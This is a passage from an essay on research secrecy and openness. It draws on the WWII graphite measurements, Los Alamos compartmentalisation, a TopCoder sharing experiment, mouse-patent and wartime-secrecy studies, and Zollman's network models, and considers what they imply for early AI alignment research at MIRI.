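| Siemens graphite, Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
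| AGX graphite, United States, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| AGOT graphite, United States, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi), 7.5 (Bothe) | 3.2 |

Fermi's first figure was nearly right, but Park and colleagues think errors in the design of his experiment brought it close by accident. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9. Both sides had used a published value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, measured at Columbia in 1935, that was about a fifth too low. A better value from Cambridge was also available.

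Bothe's graphite was worse because it contained about seven parts per million of boron, and a boron atom absorbs neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom. He tried to allow for impurities by burning some of the graphite and measuring how much the ash absorbed. The ash accounted for only 1.7 of the 9.2 millibarns, so he attributed the other 7.5 to carbon. He did not know that much of the boron escapes when graphite burns.

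Fermi had done the same test about two weeks earlier and had also found too little boron in the ash. Szilard saw that this disagreed with a manufacturer's analysis and guessed that the boron had evaporated. The manufacturer's physicist doubted this, for much the same reason as Bothe. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. But the army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. If Bothe had known of it and used the better scattering value, he could have calculated 5.0 millibarns, almost the same as the Americans' later figure.

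The graphite episode is better evidence against keeping secrets from colleagues than for keeping them from enemies. Szilard could compare two results that disagreed, while Bothe had only his own result and a colleague's mistaken report that this type of graphite contained no boron.

Even a corrected figure would not have given Germany suitable graphite. A reactor made with Bothe's graphite would have been impractically large. The Americans made their graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania company had found while trying to improve its electrodes. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940 and was short of every kind of coke for making steel. In February 1942 the German army's review acknowledged the boron but concluded that producing purer carbon was practically impossible.

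Park and colleagues make a strong case that Bothe's measurement was not the reason Germany failed to build a reactor. It is harder to rule out that German physicists would have looked for purer carbon sooner if Fermi's figure had been published in 1940. Hanle found a sugar with almost no boron in March 1942, but said it was worth pursuing only if anyone was still considering carbon. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a study of Szilard's efforts, concluded that they had probably slowed the German project in expectation, but might have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

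The American physicists could also turn a correct idea into a reactor quickly once they had the government's support. In 1942 a wartime board took over the largest graphite manufacturer's production within a week of their request for 250 tons. Alignment theorists could not obtain resources on that scale, and they had no equivalent of Fermi's pile, which started a chain reaction in December 1942 and showed everyone present that the theory was right.

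### Who knew what at Los Alamos

In 1943 the United States gathered many of its physicists at Los Alamos, a guarded site in New Mexico, to design the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that the scientists needed to talk to each other to solve the problems, according to the Nuclear Museum.

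Oppenheimer largely got the open discussion he wanted within Los Alamos. In a 1983 collection of documents from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the project's official historian describes a weekly colloquium open to all staff members and calls it a considerable departure from normal military practice. The historian thought it did more to maintain a sense of common effort than to pass on information. Oppenheimer still took secrecy towards outsiders seriously. He warned colleagues in March 1943 that if they handled it badly, the authorities would impose conditions that would make many of them leave.

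Some workers at Los Alamos were not told what the project was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalled a group of young army recruits who ran calculations on IBM punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had completed three problems in nine months when Feynman took over and Oppenheimer got permission for him to explain the work. The recruits became excited, worked at night without supervision and invented better methods. They completed nine problems in the next three months.

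Feynman said that all he had to do was tell them, but his account includes other changes. He replaced a manager who had stopped supervising the group because he was absorbed in making a machine print tables nobody needed. Feynman's team also began running two or three problems at once, using a different colour of card for each. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, credits the coloured cards with making the machines much faster. If running three problems at a time tripled the output, that would leave a threefold gain for motivation, better management and everything else. Nobody can separate these causes neatly, because the recruits may have thought of some of the improvements as a result of understanding the work.

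The recruits also became better at dealing with mistakes. An error on one card affected only its neighbours in the next cycle, then slowly spread. They realised that they could correct the main calculation without stopping it by running a small deck of about ten cards around the error, which went through faster than the full deck of 50. They could hardly have come up with this method if they had known only which holes to punch.

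At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that separated uranium for the bomb, secrecy put lives at risk. The army knew how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that the plant would never have enough in one place to be dangerous. It had not realised that far less uranium could start a deadly reaction when dissolved in water, because water slows neutrons down. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, discovered the danger when he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution. He was there only because he had insisted on visiting, against the army's policy.

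Feynman went to explain the danger. An officer told him to give the staff safety rules but not the physics behind them. He replied that the staff could not follow the rules reliably without understanding the reasons for them. A colonel thought for five minutes and gave permission. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and redesigned parts of the plant.

Sharing secrets more widely lets a spy pass on more of them. Klaus Fuchs drove to Santa Fe to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. Limiting what each person knew would have reduced what he could give away, but at Oak Ridge the same kind of rule had kept staff from recognizing a danger that a knowledgeable visitor noticed at once.

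Los Alamos could recruit in ways that a charity could not. Robert Wilson, a Princeton physicist, told Feynman the secret before Feynman had agreed to join, sure that Feynman would then feel he had to. Feynman refused and went back to his thesis, but changed his mind about three minutes later because Germany might build a bomb first. The army simply assigned the young recruits to the project. The law also punished anyone who talked, and the first test would show whether the design worked.

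MIRI's researchers already knew what their work was for, so they had less to gain from a lecture like Feynman's. Another complaint from Los Alamos is more relevant to them, because in 2017 some of them did not know what their colleagues were working on. John Manley, a physicist at the laboratory, wanted regular contact with Oak Ridge, but Groves asked him for a list of questions instead. Manley sent one and warned that nobody could think of all the relevant questions in advance.

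## Experiments and models on how much researchers should share

Nobody can rerun the fission research of 1939 or GCHQ's work on encryption under different rules, but economists have run a randomised contest on sharing and studied cases in which a war, a law or a contract suddenly changed what researchers could see of one another's work. Philosophers have used computer simulations to study how much researchers should share.

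### A contest with open and closed groups

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes a two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem. Contestants had to write a program that identifies the gene segments making up each of 100,000 genetic sequences, and an automatic test scored every program for accuracy and speed. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked them by skill, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups, so the groups were almost equal in size and ability.

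In the open group, everyone could read each program and see its score as soon as its author submitted it. In the closed group, participants could see the scores and rankings but couldn't read each other's code until the contest ended. The third group followed the closed rules for the first week and the open rules for the second. Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes. The closed group's money went to the five best programs. In the open group, the top five shared half the money, and the rest went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

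| | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and they submitted three programs each, compared with about seven. Those who answered a survey reported working 10 hours, compared with 14 in the closed group. But 30 of the 33 people in the open group read other people's code, opening an average of 34 programs each. The open group's best results were far better than the closed group's, though its typical participant did no better.

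To measure variety, three experts identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each combination of techniques as an approach. The open group tried fewer approaches, but it also submitted less than a third as many programs, so lower effort could explain part of the difference, as Boudreau and Lakhani acknowledged. The approaches people chose are better evidence that they converged. When all the approaches tried in the contest are ranked by their best scores, every program in the open group used one from the top half. Scores in the open group also tended to rise together, close behind the leader's, while scores in the closed group went up and down independently.

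The experiment had only one group under each set of rules, so one good early program could have shaped everything the open group did. The top prizes were also half as large in the open group, which may have discouraged people as much as the risk of being copied did. Boudreau and Lakhani warned against concluding that sharing during the work generally produces better solutions. The closed rules delayed disclosure by two weeks at most, so the contest also doesn't test permanent secrecy or a policy like MIRI's from 2018, which set no date for release.

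### Easier access to engineered mice

Sharing had the opposite effect on variety in mouse genetics. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice: Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can switch off a gene in a chosen organ, and Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. DuPont restricted academics' use of them until it made agreements in 1998 and 1999 with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Hundreds of strains then became easier to obtain. The agreements didn't cover knock-out mice, which lack a working copy of some gene and which academics could already use freely.

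Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used the knock-out mice as a comparison. Each strain is linked to the paper that described it, so later citations show who did further research with it and on what subjects. A general boom in mouse genetics should have increased research on all three kinds of mice, so if research on Cre-lox and Onco mice grew relative to research on knock-out mice just after the agreements, easier access was probably the reason.

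Murray and colleagues found a significant increase in follow-on research, most of it from people pursuing a wider range of subjects, and new researchers entered the field. Scientists created no fewer new mice, even though they had less control over their inventions. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Openness agreements led to a burst of novel research* tracks new keywords in the papers that cited mouse articles from 1992 to 1994. The rate of new keywords usually falls as an article ages, because later papers cover similar ground to earlier ones. For the Cre-lox and Onco articles, new keywords multiplied once access improved.

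These results are compatible with the contest's. Everyone in the contest was trying to raise the same score, so it made sense to copy the leader's work and improve it. Biologists could use a new mouse to study many questions, and they had little to gain from repeating someone else's experiment. The mice were also finished tools, while the programmers were sharing work in progress. Sharing seems more likely to narrow a search when people have the same target and can see who is ahead.

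### The break in scientific contact after 1914

The First World War split scientists into two camps, the Allies and the Central Powers, and Allied scientists kept boycotting their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used library stamps to measure how slowly journals crossed between the camps. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven from 1915 to 1918, and no German delegates attended the international mathematics congresses of 1920 and 1924.

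The share of citations going to recent work from the other camp soon fell by about 85% relative to citations of work from home. Most scientists probably didn't know about the new results, because citations to the enemy's prewar papers showed no such disproportionate fall. If scientists had known of the new research and refused to cite it, they should have stopped citing the prewar papers as well.

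To estimate the effect, Iaria and colleagues compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists in fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' publications in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who lost access to the other camp's best research also produced less work that led to a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents.

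The result held when Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other effects of the war by leaving out chemists, who did the most weapons work, and by allowing for changes that affected a whole camp or field. Scientists who had relied on foreign research were also no more likely to die than others. Output fell most among the most productive scientists and those who had relied on the most highly cited 1% of papers. This suggests that a small number of results accounted for much of the value of contact.

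The two camps' research also became less alike, judging by the titles of their papers. Isolation therefore made research more varied worldwide, but it did so by keeping scientists unaware of good work, and those who had depended on the other camp produced less.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants, about one in 25, to keep their inventions secret. They could not receive a patent while an order lasted, and anyone who disclosed the invention risked two years in prison. The inventions included radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

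Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, could not just compare secret patents with ordinary ones, because officials had chosen important inventions for secrecy. The secret patents eventually received more citations than others in the same field and year. He instead used the end of the programme, which left earlier applications secret for longer than later ones. Inventors who applied in 1940 or 1941 and received a secrecy order waited about two and a half years longer for a patent, on average, than those with similar applications and no order. By 1945 the extra wait was negligible. If secrecy impedes later research, the effect should be largest for the patents that stayed secret longest.

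Relative to ordinary patents of the same year and type, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15% more likely to be cited than one filed in 1940. The difference was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross interpreted this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually took up the hidden ideas, so secrecy delayed follow-on work more than it prevented it.

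He found no effect in the full sample or among companies with contracts from the government's wartime research office. Contractors could ask permission to show secret inventions to reliable people, especially military suppliers, which may have protected them from some of the harm. The citation records begin only in 1947, so they don't cover what other inventors did during the war.

Companies with a large share of their wartime patent applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the same technical field, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without a government customer. The companies may have given up the research or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thought they had more likely given up the research, because a shift to trade secrets should have shown up most in large companies.

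Secrecy orders withheld patent rights as well as information, so neither result measures the effect of hiding information alone. The orders did hide information, since new technical words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945. A government that needs to protect a weapon may accept a few lost years of follow-on work, but it is harder to judge whether a research group should accept that loss when it doesn't know whether its ideas are dangerous.

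### Zollman's model

All three natural experiments showed benefits from access to other people's work. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) described a situation in which scientists do better if they see less of each other's work. He adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal.

Doctors have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor uses whichever treatment seems better, then updates that opinion based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Only using the new treatment produces evidence about it, so if every doctor gives it up, the group never goes back to it.

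In Zollman's example, four researchers start with different estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better. A puts it at 0.33, B at 0.49, C at 0.51 and D at 0.66, so only C and D try it. Each has a 0.4 probability of getting a discouraging result if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. So if the treatment is better, both get a discouraging result 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

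D starts with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or about 1.94, that the new treatment is better. Each discouraging result multiplies those odds by 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. After one discouraging result they are about 1.29, a probability of 0.56. After two they are about 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

The table compares two groups. In the first, everyone sees both results. In the second, the researchers form a line in the order C, A, B, D, and see only their own results and those of their immediate neighbours.

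| Researcher | Opinion at the start | After both results, everyone linked | After the same results, in a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When everyone is linked, all four opinions fall below 0.5 and the group abandons the better treatment for good. In the line, D hasn't heard about C's result and tries the treatment again. If her next two results are encouraging, her neighbour B's opinion rises to 0.59 and B starts using it as well. But there is a 40% chance that D's next result is discouraging, and then she gives up too. Having fewer links gives the group another chance to learn which treatment is better, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

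Zollman simulated groups of different sizes thousands of times. Groups arranged in a circle, where each person saw two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than groups where everyone saw everyone else, but took much longer. Zollman then tested every possible arrangement of up to six people and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability. The total number of links mattered more than how evenly people shared them, so groups did not settle on the worse method mainly because everyone followed one prominent person.

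### How narrow the effect is

Zollman had made the two methods almost equal, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated his simulations with a wider range of values. For ten people who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the circle's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method's success rate was 51%, and vanished when it was 52.5%.

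Larger groups also had less to gain from isolation. With 100 people and Zollman's original success rates, the fully linked group found the better method in 99.12% of simulations and took an average of 20 rounds. The circle always found it but took 1,977 rounds, almost 100 times as long.

Isolation helped only when groups were small, each round produced little data and the methods were hard to tell apart. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues thought there were better remedies than hiding evidence, such as keeping some people working on the less popular method or requiring more data before anyone drops it. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, people sometimes try the method they think is worse. If they do this often enough, fully linked groups do better than circles, although this difference also shrinks when one method is clearly better.

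In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argued more broadly that sparse networks, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change their habits can all help a group in the same way, by keeping several solutions in use while it moves towards agreement. On this view, a research group should care most about whether anyone is still pursuing the alternatives. Limiting communication is one way to make sure someone is, but it is often slow.

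### What applies to a few dozen people with vague problems

Early alignment theory resembled the cases in which Zollman's effect appears, because the field was tiny, results were rare and nobody could easily tell which approach was better. An approach that everyone dropped would stop producing evidence, as the new treatment does in the model. A few researchers who stubbornly pursued unfashionable ideas could therefore have been valuable, wherever they published.

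But Zollman's doctors know both options from the start and all interpret each trial's result in the same way, whereas decision theorists had to invent their options. When Dai found a game that agents using updateless decision theory lost, he changed the theory so that agents chose whole policies. He created a new option rather than slightly lowering his confidence in the theory and switching to a rival. The model also leaves out the definitions, objections and proof techniques that spread through forum discussion.

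The evidence on reuse probably applies best to early alignment theory. People can use a definition or method of proof, like an engineered mouse, for purposes its inventor never considered. Slepnev's use of Löb's theorem to make programs cooperate led to work by people he had not collaborated with. The studies of mice, patents and wartime science all suggest that hiding such results does harm, though they average over thousands of papers or patents. In a field of a few dozen people, one interested reader can have a larger effect than that average.

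The fall in effort may not carry over to alignment theory. TopCoder's programmers competed for money and could lose a prize to someone who improved their code. Dai said that forums gave him feedback and a reason to work, and Polymath's contributors wrote more on days when more people took part. When the reward is attention from people who understand the problem, openness may encourage effort.

Convergence is a more plausible danger, particularly on a forum where newcomers can see from the votes what established members like. It may help if people make their first attempts separately and then share them. The contest group that did this had the highest median score and a better top score than the closed group, but it was only one group.

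The Innovation Growth Lab, an organisation that promotes experiments in innovation policy, drew a similar lesson from the contest. It advised sharing unfinished work when people already know an effective solution and waiting until the end when they don't. That would seem to favour separate work in agent foundations, where nobody had a satisfactory theory. But the contest problem was of a different kind, because participants knew from the first day what counted as a good answer and a computer could score one automatically.

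The natural experiments follow what people did with finished papers, patents and mice, so they give little information about how a group turns a worry about self-modifying machines into an answerable question. An experiment on that would need judges to decide which questions were worth asking, and the experts who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy disagreed about its value.
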